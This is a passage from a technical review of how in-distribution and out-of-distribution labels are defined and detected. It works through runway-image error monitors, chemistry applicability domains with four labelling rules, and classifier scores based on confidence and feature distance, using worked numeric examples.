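The error rule gives the same label to an ordinary but difficult photograph of a cat and to an aeroplane. The cause of the error may not matter when deciding whether to reject a prediction, but it affects what to do next. More training photographs might help with the cat, while the aeroplane needs a new class or permanent rejection.

Averly and Chao partly solve this by reporting separate results for each kind of error. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) go further by evaluating OOD detection and the prediction of ordinary errors together, using two scoring functions. They found that OOD-based methods gave notable gains when the shift was simple or the OOD inputs differed greatly from the ID ones, but only marginal gains when the two were similar.

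Dario, Guérin and colleagues assign the different problems to different monitors. In their runway experiment, one monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the specified operating conditions. A second compared four properties of the image, such as brightness and saturation, with those of the training images. The third checked whether the model's internal features fell inside boxes drawn around the features of correct training detections. They scored all three monitors against whether the model had made an error. The model made errors on 20.2% of 2,212 simulated images. All figures in the table are shares of the whole test set.

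| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Model features | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three together | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

The monitors caught mostly different errors, which supports using them together. But together they still missed about half of the errors and unnecessarily rejected nearly a third of all images. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that this is not good enough for a safety-critical system.

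They then corrupted the images with noise, fog, blur and extra brightness. With the strongest noise, the model got 81.6% of images wrong. The image-property monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting every image, including the 18.4% that the model got right. The feature monitor caught errors on just 4.7% of images. A monitor that depends on the model's features can fail when corruption disturbs those features. The error label still correctly recorded the failures that the monitor missed, so the weakness is in the monitor and not the label.

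### Whether to call it out-of-distribution

An error label does not show where an input came from. Li and colleagues argue that current detectors are built to answer the wrong question, and want methods that at least try to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. They add that designers deliberately build networks whose predictions stay the same under harmless changes, such as an object moving across the frame. A network's errors reveal less about such changes as it gets better at ignoring them.

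Researchers use different terms. Averly and Chao still use "OOD detection", as do Zhu and colleagues, while Guérin and colleagues use "out-of-model-scope" (OMS). Dario and colleagues limit "OOD monitor" to monitors that examine only the input data or related measurements, and call any monitor that uses the model's features or outputs an OMS monitor. By this definition, a confidence detector is an OMS monitor even in a test with ordinary in/out labels, so the term describes the signal a monitor uses as well as its goal.

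The choice of name affects how readers understand a result. If a model is 93.7% accurate on ordinary images and the test set has one new-class image for every hundred ordinary ones, about 86% of the inputs the error rule labels OOD would be ordinary images from the same source as the training data. A detector could score well on that test while recognising hardly any of the new classes.

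## Regression models: four labelling rules on the same data

A regression model predicts a number, such as the strength of an alloy, and its prediction is almost never exactly right. A classifier's model scope contains every input it gets right, but a regression model's scope would be nearly empty under that rule unless someone decides how large an error to tolerate. Chemists and materials scientists have dealt with this problem for decades, and they call the region where a model's predictions can be trusted its applicability domain.

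### The applicability domain

The term became established with quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) models, which predict a chemical's effects, such as toxicity, from its molecular structure. The OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004), agreed by its member countries, state that any such model a regulator considers should have "a defined domain of applicability". They explain that a model can make reliable predictions only for certain structures, properties and mechanisms. They do not specify how to draw the boundary, but they recommend further work on it.

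Several ways of defining a model's applicability domain were soon in use. Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*, compared boxes around the range of each chemical feature, convex hulls, distances from the training compounds and density estimates. They found no strict rules for choosing a distance threshold, so the user has to pick one. To check each boundary, they compared the model's error on compounds inside and outside it, and took lower error outside as a sign that the boundary was badly drawn. Researchers in this tradition define the domain by closeness to the training data and use prediction error only to test that definition.

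There is still no settled method for estimating the domain. *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026), a paper on a chemistry software library, lists 11 ways to estimate it. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models*, which covers models of thyroid hormone disruption, found that 32 of them, about 37%, had no explicit domain.

### Four definitions

In *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2025) accept that there is no "absolute ground truth" for whether an input is in the domain. They define four labelling rules and test one detector against all of them. Each rule uses information that the detector never receives, such as the true value of the property.

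| Rule | What gets a label | Condition for ID |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical similarity | One material | Experts consider it close to the training materials |
| Single residual | One input | Normalised error below 1.0 |
| Group error | A group of inputs | Normalised error below 1.0 |
| Group uncertainty | A group of inputs | Miscalibration area below that of a naive model, about 0.2 to 0.3 |

The chemical rule needs no measured property, so it can label materials that nobody has tested. The dataset that Schultz and colleagues call Diffusion gives the energy an impurity atom needs to move through a host metal. The hosts in its 408 host-impurity pairs are alkaline earth, transition or post-transition metals. The rule labels new pairs with hosts from these families as ID, and pairs with unfamiliar hosts, such as noble gases or actinides, as OOD.

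Adding a small amount of a new element often barely changes an alloy, but a model trained without that element cannot predict its effect. Schultz and colleagues therefore label such alloys OOD, even where a metallurgist judging by chemistry alone might expect ordinary behaviour.

For the single-residual rule, let y be the true value and ŷ the prediction. The normalised error is

E = |y − ŷ| / MAD,

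where MAD, the mean absolute deviation, is the average distance of the training values from their mean. The group rule uses the root mean squared error (RMSE) over the N inputs in a group, divided by the standard deviation σ_y of the training values:

E = RMSE / σ_y, with RMSE = √(Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / N).

The cutoff of 1.0 comes from a model that always predicts the mean. On data like the training data, its normalised error is 1.0 for a large group of inputs and averages 1.0 for single inputs. A model that does no better than this on some inputs has learned nothing useful about them.

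Single inputs, however, can easily meet an average of 1.0 by chance. If the property is normally distributed, 57.5% of its values lie within one MAD of the mean, so more than half of all inputs would count as ID for the naive model. Even if a model's errors were typically twice σ_y, about 31% of its predictions would be close enough to the true value to count as ID. In a group of 100 such inputs, large and small errors average out. The group's normalised error would be about 2.0, give or take 0.14, so the group would almost always be OOD.

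The fourth rule concerns the model's error bars. The models are ensembles, which average the predictions of many submodels. The spread of those predictions, after a correction based on past errors, gives an uncertainty σ_c for each input. Dividing each error by its uncertainty gives z = (y − ŷ)/σ_c. If the uncertainties are accurate, the z values should follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The miscalibration area measures the departure from it:

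E = ∫ |O(z) − Φ(z)| dz.

O(z) is the share of observed values at or below z, and Φ(z) is the share expected under the normal distribution. If the errors are normally distributed but s times as large as the error bars imply, the area is about 0.80 × |s − 1|. An area of 0.25 corresponds to errors about 31% larger or smaller than the error bars imply. The cutoff again comes from a naive model, which predicts the mean for every input and gives σ_y as its uncertainty. The naive model's area depends on the values in the group, so the cutoff varies.

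This rule cannot label inputs individually. With only one observation, O(z) jumps from 0 to 1, and the area is at least 0.80 even if the prediction is perfect.

The two group rules can give different labels. Suppose σ_y is 10. A group with typical errors of 20 and error bars of 20 is OOD by error but ID by uncertainty. A group with typical errors of 2 and error bars of 0.5 is ID by error but OOD by uncertainty. Schultz and colleagues argue that the first group is ID in some sense, because accurate error bars show that the model still provides useful information about those inputs. Valentin's proposal for classifiers is similar in that it also tests whether the uncertainty estimate holds. Schultz and colleagues leave open whether the uncertainty rule should be used alone, combined with the others or dropped.

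### Distance from the training data as the detector

The detector uses only an input's features. It estimates the density of the training data with kernel density estimation (KDE), which places a small bump on every training point and adds the bumps together. The dissimilarity of a new input x is

d = 1 − KDE(x) / max KDE,

where the maximum is the highest density at any training point. An input in the densest part of the training data has d = 0. The bumps have a limited width, so any input beyond the reach of all of them has d = 1.

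For example, suppose a single feature has training values 0, 0.5, 1 and 3, and each bump reaches a distance of 1. A training point at distance r < 1 then contributes 1 − r² to the density, apart from a constant that cancels. The density is highest at 0.5, where the points at 0, 0.5 and 1 contribute 0.75, 1 and 0.75, for a total of 2.5.

| New input | Total contribution | d |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
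| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 0 | 1 |

The input at 2 lies inside the convex hull of the training data, but d places it outside the domain because no training point is near it. The input at 3 matches a training point exactly but still gets 0.6, because one isolated example is weak support. The inputs at 2 and 50 get the same score, although a model would probably do much worse at 50.

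The detector accepts an input as ID if d is below a threshold. Schultz and colleagues choose the threshold that maximises F1, a combination of precision (the share of accepted inputs that are ID) and recall (the share of ID inputs that the detector accepts).

### The diffusion data under each rule

The table shows the results for the diffusion data. The three rules that need a property model use bagged linear regression, an ensemble of linear models fitted to different resamples of the data.

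| Rule | Area under the curve | Baseline | Precision at the chosen threshold | Recall at the chosen threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical similarity | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Single residual | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Group error | 1.00 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Group uncertainty | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.00 |

These are areas under the precision-recall curve, not AUROCs, with ID as the positive class. The baseline is the share of test cases that are ID, which is the score of a detector that accepts every input. The 0.50 in the last row is therefore slightly worse than accepting every input, and the 0.93 for single residuals should be compared with 0.59, not 0.50.

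The chemical test also uses different inputs from the other three. Schultz and colleagues removed one of the 408 original pairs at a time, fitted the density to the rest, and computed d for the removed pair and for every newly generated pair. They then combined the results and drew equal numbers of ID and OOD cases. Of the generated pairs, 1,273 have an ID label, so before that draw only one ID case in 1,274 was an original pair, and about nine in ten had a transition metal as host. The test therefore mostly measures whether d accepts new combinations from familiar families, and d often rejects them. A threshold strict enough for 95% precision accepts only 20% of the ID cases. Pairs with lanthanide hosts have the opposite problem. The rule labels them OOD, but they lie closer to the training data than expected.

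For the other three rules, the test inputs come from the 408 original pairs. In some splits, the researchers held out a random fifth of the data. In others, they sorted the data into two or three clusters of similar inputs, resampled within each cluster, and held out a whole cluster to get test inputs far from the training data. The two group rules use the same groups, so the comparison between them is the fairest in the table.

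The error and uncertainty rules disagree most strikingly on the inputs farthest from the training data. Under the uncertainty rule, recall was 1.00 and precision equalled the baseline, so the best threshold accepted every input. If the group with the highest d had been OOD, rejecting it would have raised precision without lowering recall, so that group must be ID by uncertainty. But it must be OOD by error, because d separated ID from OOD groups perfectly under that rule. The linear models predicted those inputs badly, but their error bars were still better than the naive model's.

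The choice of property model also affects how many cases are ID by uncertainty. On the diffusion data, the share that were ID by group error stayed between 47% and 53% across four types of model, but the share that were ID by uncertainty ranged from 6% for an ensemble of neural networks to 53% for linear regression. With a random forest, which averages decision trees, 18% were ID by uncertainty and the area under the curve was 1.00.

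The poor result for linear regression is unusual for the detector. Schultz and colleagues tested 20 combinations of dataset and model. The detector beat the baseline in all 20 under both error rules, and had a perfect F1 in 16 under the group-error rule. Under the uncertainty rule, F1 was perfect in nine combinations, the area fell below the baseline in two, and one other had no ID groups.

The diffusion data also gave the weakest chemical result. The other datasets had areas of 0.84 to 1.00, but some of their chemical tests were easy. For the two steel datasets, most of the ID materials were training alloys or slightly altered copies of them, and the OOD materials were 15 alloys based on copper, aluminium or very different mixtures of iron.

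The four areas show that the same detector can look perfect or useless on the same dataset, depending on the labelling rule. They do not establish which rule is right. Nor do they establish that group error is the easiest property to predict from distance, because the baselines and test inputs differ and the perfect score depends on how the researchers formed the groups.

### Chemical families and prediction errors

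A chemical label is most useful if the model does worse on unfamiliar chemical families. For superconductors, Schultz and colleagues could cite earlier work in which models trained on one class of material failed on the others. A recent benchmark suggests that models often do no worse on unfamiliar families.

Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *MOOD*, divided materials into two groups in 15 ways, for example by whether they were oxides or had cubic crystals. Each time, they labelled the larger group ID and the smaller one OOD, and trained models only on the ID materials. Across five properties and four types of neural network, this gave 264 usable combinations. The models had a larger average error on the OOD group in only 153 of them. In the other 111, a rule that compared the two groups' errors would not flag the OOD materials.

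All 15 detectors performed close to chance at separating the groups, with average AUROCs between 0.496 and 0.531. A KDE detector reached 0.518. Where the model did worse on the OOD group, detectors based on distance or density improved as the gap in error grew. For the best detector, a doubling of the OOD error relative to the ID error was associated with an AUROC about 0.18 higher, although the gap explained less than half of the variation.

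The benchmark does not directly test the method that Schultz and colleagues propose. They computed density from chemical features selected for each property, while Yu and colleagues used features from inside a network trained to predict the property. For three of the five properties, even a classifier trained on the in/out labels could not use those network features to separate the two groups. Yu and colleagues suggest that a network predicting a material's resistance to compression may need only broad signals, such as the material's density and the stiffness of its bonds, and may lose the details that identify a chemical family. If so, a detector using those features cannot recover the chemical label, and the label may have little bearing on the prediction.

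### Groups formed by the detector's own score

For the error and uncertainty rules, Schultz and colleagues sorted the held-out inputs by d, split the sorted list into ten groups, and tested whether d could predict the groups' labels. The detector therefore had some influence on the labels used to judge it.

Suppose the normalised group error rises steadily from 0.80 in the group nearest the training data to 1.25 in the farthest. If the errors and property values are normally distributed, the single-residual rule labels 68% of the nearest group ID and 48% of the farthest, so the distance d is a poor predictor of any one input's label. But under the group rule, all the groups below 1.0 are ID and all those above it are OOD, so d separates them perfectly. Grouping by d hides the inputs whose errors do not fit the trend. Large groups can therefore make a weak trend look like a perfect rule, but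 they would not create a trend where there was none, because if error were unrelated to d, all the groups would have similar errors.

Schultz and colleagues acknowledge this as a possible leak, but they think its effect is modest because d does well under the chemical and single-residual rules, which involve no grouping. They also attribute some of the perfect scores to how they formed the groups, and warn that choosing the threshold by F1 can overfit.

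The answer is convincing evidence that d contains information about errors. On the diffusion data, single residuals gave 0.93 without grouping, against a baseline of 0.59. But the answer does not show how much of the rise to 1.00 came from averaging out luck and how much from sorting by d. Grouping the same inputs by chemical family or by cluster would help separate the two effects.

Schultz and colleagues also tested how the method fails, using artificial data generated from a known formula. The data had no distinct clusters, so every held-out cluster lay close to the training data. The uncertainty rule labelled the inputs nearest the training data OOD. Schultz and colleagues describe this as a failure to produce good labels, because those inputs "should ideally be ID". This assumes that a good label follows distance, which the experiment was supposed to test.

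In another test, they shuffled the true values so that the features no longer predicted them. All the groups became OOD, although the inputs were unchanged. This is reasonable for an applicability domain, since a model that has learned nothing can't be trusted on any input.

### Choosing the cutoff

A cutoff of 1.0 only requires a model to predict better than the mean does, which is a low standard for most purposes. Schultz and colleagues lowered the cutoff for single residuals in a test using a random forest on artificial data, and kept the predictions the same.

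| Cutoff for ID | Chosen threshold on d | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.72 |

At an error threshold of 0.25, the detector became stricter and still worked. At 0.01, most inputs were labelled OOD, and those still labelled ID were largely ones where the prediction happened to be almost exact. The detector could not identify these inputs by distance, and about four in five of the inputs it accepted were OOD.

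The threshold also depends on which kind of reliability the user needs. Jacobs, Schultz and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance*, applied the method to 33 properties and gave every material two labels, one for the prediction and one for its error bar. For lithium conductivity, the threshold on d was 0.99 for the prediction and 0.88 for the error bar. A material at 0.95 would be inside the domain for its predicted conductivity but outside it for the error bar.

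Each property has its own model and therefore its own domain, so the same material can be ID for one property and OOD for another. Jacobs and colleagues screened about 19 million possible catalysts, and roughly half were outside the stability model's domain. Further filters for stability and activity left 12,530 candidates. Only 177 of these were in the domain of the thermal expansion model, which had 137 training examples.

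Meng, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening*, used the method in a search of about 5.5 million compounds. The work function is the energy needed to remove an electron from a material's surface, and very low or high values are useful in electronics. Meng and colleagues repeat that no universal ground truth exists and let the user choose a tolerable error. They wanted highly reliable predictions, so they lowered the cutoff for group error from 1.0 to about 0.5. An error of 0.5 means the model accounts for about 75% of the variation in the property, while 1.0 means it accounts for none.

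This choice gave a threshold of d = 0.97. In a test on known surfaces, the detector accepted an OOD surface in only 0.64% of all cases. The detector then kept about 95% of the roughly 11 million surfaces in the search. After more detailed calculations on the most promising ones, Meng and colleagues identified 209 surfaces with very low work functions and 227 with very high ones.

The domain also excluded some of the materials that might be of most interest in such a search. Every training surface with a work function above 7 electronvolts was labelled OOD. Meng and colleagues take this as a sign that predictions in that range are less reliable, and their workflow gives low priority to any new surface that the detector flags.

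## Confidence and feature distance as stand-in labels

Labelling an input by the model's error requires the correct answer, which an operator rarely has. Anyone who can run the network can compute confidence and feature distance without that answer for any input, including an object that no annotator can name, and the computation is light enough to run on millions of inputs. Adding a threshold turns either number into an in/out label. This proxy label is only as good as the link between the number and what the user means by out-of-distribution.

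### Scores from the class outputs

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit, which can take any value. The softmax function converts the logits l₁ to l_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(l_k) / Σⱼ exp(l_j).

Most scores of this kind are simple functions of the logits or the probabilities:

- Confidence, or maximum softmax probability, is the largest p_k. A low value suggests an OOD input.
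- Entropy is H = −Σ p_k log p_k. It is 0 when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log K, when all K classes have the same probability. A high value suggests an OOD input.
- Energy is E = −log Σ exp(l_k). Familiar inputs tend to produce large logits and therefore low energy, so a high value suggests an OOD input.

The table applies these formulas to four invented inputs, given to a classifier of aeroplanes, cats and trucks.

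| Input | Logits for aeroplane, cat, truck | Confidence | Entropy | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 5, 1 | 0.96 | 0.18 | −5.04 |
| B | −2, 2, −2 | 0.96 | 0.18 | −2.04 |
| C | 0, 3, 3 | 0.49 | 0.79 | −3.72 |
| D | 2, 2.65, 2 | 0.49 | 1.05 | −3.36 |

A and B have the same probabilities because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Energy also depends on the logits' overall size, so B is the most OOD of the four by energy, although its confidence is as high as A's. C and D have the same confidence, but D has higher entropy because its probability is spread over three classes instead of two. Three researchers who each used a different score to label these inputs could disagree about B, C and D without any of them making a mistake.

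### Scores from distances between features

Other scores use the network's features. Let f(x) be the features of input x, and let μ_c be the average features of the training images in class c. The covariance matrix Σ records how widely features spread around their class average in each direction. The squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

D²(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

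Because of the factor Σ⁻¹, a step of a given length counts for more in a direction where the training features hardly vary.

The nearest-neighbour score does without class averages. It is the distance from the input to its k-th nearest training example:

d_k(x) = ‖f(x) − f(x₍ₖ₎)‖,

where x₍ₖ₎ is that training example. Using the k-th neighbour instead of the first makes the score less sensitive to a single odd training image.

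Suppose a network has two features, and four training images of cats lie at (−3, 0.5), (−3, −0.5), (3, 0.5) and (3, −0.5). Two might be close-ups of faces and two might show the whole animal. The mean of all four is (0, 0), with a variance of 9 in the first feature and 0.25 in the second. The other classes have the same spread but are too far away to matter.

| Features of the new input | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Distance to the second-nearest cat |
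|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3.04 |
| (3, 0) | 1 | 0.50 |
| (0, 2) | 16 | 3.35 |

The input at (3, 0) is farther from the average than the one at (0, 2) in ordinary distance, but its Mahalanobis distance is much smaller because cats vary so much in the first feature. The input at (0, 0) has the lowest possible Mahalanobis distance, although no training cat is near it. It is almost as unusual as the input at (0, 2) according to the nearest-neighbour score.

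### Sorting unlabelled images during training

Researchers use these signals as labels, not only as detectors, when they sort unlabelled images during training. They usually do this for outlier exposure, a method that trains a network to give every class the same probability on images from outside its classes. A large collection of internet images is an easy source of outliers, but it will also contain some ID images, and removing those by hand takes a lot of work.

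*Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses the network's own features to sort unlabelled images. The labelled images came from CIFAR-10 and the unlabelled ones from Tiny-ImageNet, whose 200 classes include six breeds of dog. The method repeats the sorting in each epoch, or pass through the training data.

1. The network computes features for every image, labelled or not.
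2. An algorithm called k-means divides the images into 1,000 groups with similar features.
3. For each group, the method calculates the share of images that carry one particular class label, such as "dog".
4. If that share is above 80%, every unlabelled image in the group becomes ID and receives the same class label.
5. All other unlabelled images count as OOD, and the network learns to give them equal class probabilities.

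If 85 images in a group of 100 are labelled as dogs, the method labels the 15 unlabelled images as dogs too. If only 75 are labelled as dogs, it treats the other 25 as OOD, even if they all show dogs. The method repeats the sorting in each epoch, so it can correct such a mistake later.

Sorting the unlabelled images by group improved OOD detection. When Yang and colleagues treated every unlabelled image as OOD, the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.9% to 91.9%, because the training lowered its confidence on some cats and dogs. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, the classifier also accepted 50.5% of OOD images. Sorting reduced this to 40.9%. Also training the network to predict each image's group lowered it to 36.2%, with an accuracy of 92.9%.

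Yang and colleagues also tried sorting by confidence, which did worse. One version accepted every unlabelled image whose confidence was above a fixed threshold. Another accepted a fixed share of the images, starting with those the network was most confident about, and gave the worst results. It admitted many wrong images early on, when the network had learned little, and the network then trained on its own mistakes.

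In *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) went back to sorting images by the network's outputs, but left doubtful ones unlabelled. Their procedure on CIFAR-10 has five steps.

1. Train the network on the labelled images alone for 30 epochs.
2. Compute the energy of every labelled image. Set a lower threshold that 10% of these images fall below, and an upper threshold that 30% of them exceed.
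3. Label an unlabelled image ID if its energy is below the lower threshold, and give it the class that the network ranks first. Label it OOD if its energy is above the upper threshold. Leave out anything in between.
4. Train on the images sorted in this way, and sort them again in every epoch.
5. After 200 epochs, train for another 200 with the final set of labels.

These thresholds are meant to supply clean training examples, and a rule can do that while failing to recognise most ID images. They would make a very poor definition of ID. As Peng and colleagues set them, the rule would have labelled 30% of the known CIFAR-10 training images OOD and left another 60% undecided.

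Peng and colleagues checked the proxy labels against the images' real categories. At the end of training, 80% of the ID labels were correct, compared with 14% for ET-OOD, an earlier method based on clustering. Of the OOD labels, 92.9% were correct, but a high figure is expected because most of the collection was OOD. The counts for the two methods imply that about 10,800 of the 100,000 unlabelled images showed CIFAR-10 classes. The new method labelled about 1,900 of these as ID, left out about 2,500, and wrongly labelled the other 6,400 or so, well over half, as OOD.

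The resulting detector still accepted far fewer OOD images than ET-OOD, 13.1% compared with 22.8%. Without the undecided group, it accepted 20.5%. Peng and colleagues report a weaker result of 60.4% with the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 as ID. Because the final test used labels based on category, errors in the energy-based labels could show up as worse detection.

### Test classes graded by the model's confidence

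Confidence can also determine what goes into a test. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, kept the new-class rule for in/out labels but used each classifier's confidence to grade the new classes from easy to hard. They wanted to replace ImageNet-O, whose images had been chosen because they fooled one network, a ResNet-50. All 524 other classifiers they tested did better on ImageNet-O than that ResNet-50, so a good score might only mean that a classifier makes different mistakes from the ResNet-50.

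Their procedure builds a separate test for each classifier:

1. Take the ImageNet-21K classes that are not in ImageNet-1K, and remove any that overlap with an ID class. This includes duplicates, broader and narrower terms, and objects that usually appear together, such as a pool table and a pool ball.
2. Draw 200 images from each remaining class, and set 50 of them aside for testing.
3. Average the classifier's confidence over the other 150. A higher average means a harder class.
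4. Sort the classes by this average, and form every possible group of 1,000 neighbouring classes in the sorted list.
5. Choose 11 of these groups at equal intervals, from the easiest (level 0) to the hardest (level 10). Measure the AUROC of each group's test images against ordinary ImageNet images.

Every classifier came close to chance at level 10, partly because the procedure picks the classes on which the classifier is most confident. Most OOD classes appeared at every level for at least one classifier, which led Galil and colleagues to call difficulty usually "subjective". An exception was the viceroy butterfly, which looks so much like the monarch, an ID class, that every classifier labelled more than half of its pictures "monarch". If confidence defined the in/out label, the viceroy would be ID for most networks, and many other classes would be ID for some networks and OOD for others.

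Comparing two classifiers is awkward because each has its own test. Galil and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair at the extremes. If classifier A does better on its own hardest classes than B does on B's, then A must also do better than B on B's hardest classes, because no classes are harder for A than its own hardest ones. This assumes that the classes with the highest average confidence also have the lowest AUROC, which need not be true. Suppose every ID image has a confidence of 0.9. If every image in one class has a confidence of 0.8, the detector separates that class perfectly. If half the images in another class have a confidence of 1.0 and the other half 0.5, that class averages only 0.75, but its AUROC is 0.5. The procedure would rank the first class as harder because its average confidence is higher.

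Grading did reveal differences that a single score would not show. One version of CLIP, which matches images with class names, outperformed 96% of the other classifiers on average but fell below the median at level 10. Galil and colleagues suggest that similar names, such as "monarch butterfly" and "viceroy butterfly", make the hardest classes especially difficult for it.

Model behaviour also affects the labels "near-OOD" and "far-OOD" in a common benchmark. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, explain that OpenOOD divides the test sets for CIFAR classifiers by content. ImageNet's classes are too varied for that, so OpenOOD divides its test sets by how hard they are to detect. The paper studies curvature, which measures how sharply a network's loss changes when its weights change slightly. For CIFAR-10, the largest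 curvature was 6.1 times the in-distribution value on near-OOD data and 16.9 times on far-OOD data. For ImageNet, the ratios were 1.7 and 2.8. The CIFAR-10 result is good evidence that curvature grows as the content becomes less familiar. The ImageNet result is weaker evidence because "far" already means "easy to detect" there, so any score that tends to agree with existing detectors would show a similar rise.

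### What the features leave out

Li and colleagues argue against using confidence and feature distance to detect out-of-distribution inputs, and their argument applies equally to using these signals as labels. Neither signal shows whether an input came from a different source, and training on ID classes does not reward a network for learning features that would.

The network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks had learned its task well, with about 95% accuracy on those classes, but its features barely separated dogs from the ID images. Fur and legs are enough to tell a cat from a truck, and dogs have both. The network never needed to learn how cats differ from dogs, so its features contained little information that a distance measure could use to separate them.

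Li and colleagues then looked for the same problem in four networks trained on ImageNet. They trained a linear classifier on features of both ID and OOD images, although a real detector would not have the OOD images, and tested it on held-out images. It still made errors on the harder OOD sets. They call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses these features, which is too strong because a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary and a curved one might do better. Still, a detector that has seen only ID images is unlikely to find a boundary that this classifier missed after training on labelled examples of both kinds.

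Even when the features contain the right information, irrelevant ones can obscure it. Suppose ID inputs have 512 independent features that each follow N(0, 1), and OOD inputs differ only in one feature, which has a mean of 3. Distance from the ID average in that feature alone gives an AUROC of 0.97. Adding 31 irrelevant features lowers it to about 0.76, and using all 512 features gives about 0.58.

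Li and colleagues measured this effect by using OOD data to choose feature directions. They ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which features vary most, on ID and OOD images together. They kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 strongest directions, whichever gave Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. However, the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the same detector worse on Textures and on iNaturalist, a set of wildlife photographs. Choosing the right directions therefore requires some knowledge of q, the distribution of OOD inputs, just as choosing a likelihood ratio does.

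### Unsure about old classes, confident about new ones

A classifier can have low confidence on an ordinary input. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so the classifier divides its probability among several correct answers. Li and colleagues compared these photographs with the new classes in ImageNet-OOD, and scores based on logits separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A rule based on confidence would label many of these photographs OOD, although they come from the same source as the training data.

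High confidence on new classes is also common. Across 14 networks and three OOD sets, an average of 66.5% of OOD images passed a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of ID images. When entropy, energy or the largest logit was used instead of confidence, more than 60% still passed. In a simpler test, a small network trained only on cars and trucks had nearly the same range of confidence on pictures of dogs as on pictures of trucks.

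Some of the other evidence is less convincing. Li and colleagues report that every logit-based score performed close to chance on the "striped" class of Textures, and they attribute this to overconfidence. But many of those images show zebras, so the confidence may be justified.

A similar doubt applies to their main language example. They tested a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ID sentence pairs, the model also accepted about 95% of pairs based on image captions, so it separated the two no better than chance. But the same three answers apply to the caption pairs, so the new-class rule would label them ID, and the model's high confidence may often have been justified.

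### Ensembles, outliers and larger networks

Several popular methods are meant to make these signals more reliable. One is to measure epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which model is right given limited data. An ensemble estimates it from the disagreement between several models. If two models each assign a probability of 0.5 to "cat" and 0.5 to "dog", the average prediction is uncertain but the models agree, so the epistemic uncertainty is zero. If one assigns a probability of 1 to "cat" and the other assigns a probability of 1 to "dog", the average prediction is the same, but all the uncertainty is epistemic.

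Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as ID data accumulates, while OOD inputs do not become rarer. They tested this by taking a network with fixed features and fitting a range of plausible final layers to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training data, these layers became more alike, and OOD detection got worse until it approached that of a single model. This supports their objection when only the final layer varies, but it does not directly test ensembles whose members learn different features.

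Outlier exposure works when the training outliers resemble the inputs the detector will later receive. For a CIFAR-10 network, it improved detection on most sets of new classes but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on images of known classes whose appearance had changed. Training on outliers had made the network less confident on many unfamiliar images, including some that it could otherwise have classified correctly.

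Adding an explicit "other" class has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network put bottles and cans in the "other" class, as intended, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

Larger networks with broader training do better, though progress is slow on difficult data. Even for the largest network in Li and colleagues' comparison, trained on internet-scale data, a linear classifier with access to OOD examples had an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD. Detection with confidence improved sharply for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but Li and colleagues point out that the ImageNet-OOD images come from the same collection. However, Bitterwolf and colleagues found no special advantage on classes seen in pretraining, so broader features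 may explain more of the improvement than familiarity with the test classes.

### Where the signals work

A signal can be a useful stand-in for a property it doesn't measure if the two are usually correlated, as they often are on data far from the training data. The CIFAR-10 network that Peng and colleagues trained on sorted outliers detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.999 and celebrity faces with 0.991, but reached only 0.788 on mirror images of CIFAR-10 photographs. Mirroring a photograph of a truck doesn't change its correct label, so the lower score is a failure only for a user who wants to detect mirroring.

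The signals are also good at predicting errors, as Averly and Chao found for confidence on ordinary ImageNet images. Galil and colleagues found that classifiers whose confidence separates correct answers from errors well also tend to detect new classes well. The rank correlation was 0.43 across all the classifiers at the middle level of difficulty, and between 0.54 and 0.77 among the most accurate fifth. For a user who only wants to avoid mistakes, this weakens the objection from Li and colleagues. Flagging an ambiguous ID photograph is a false alarm under the new-class rule, but it prevents an error if the classifier would have misclassified the photograph.

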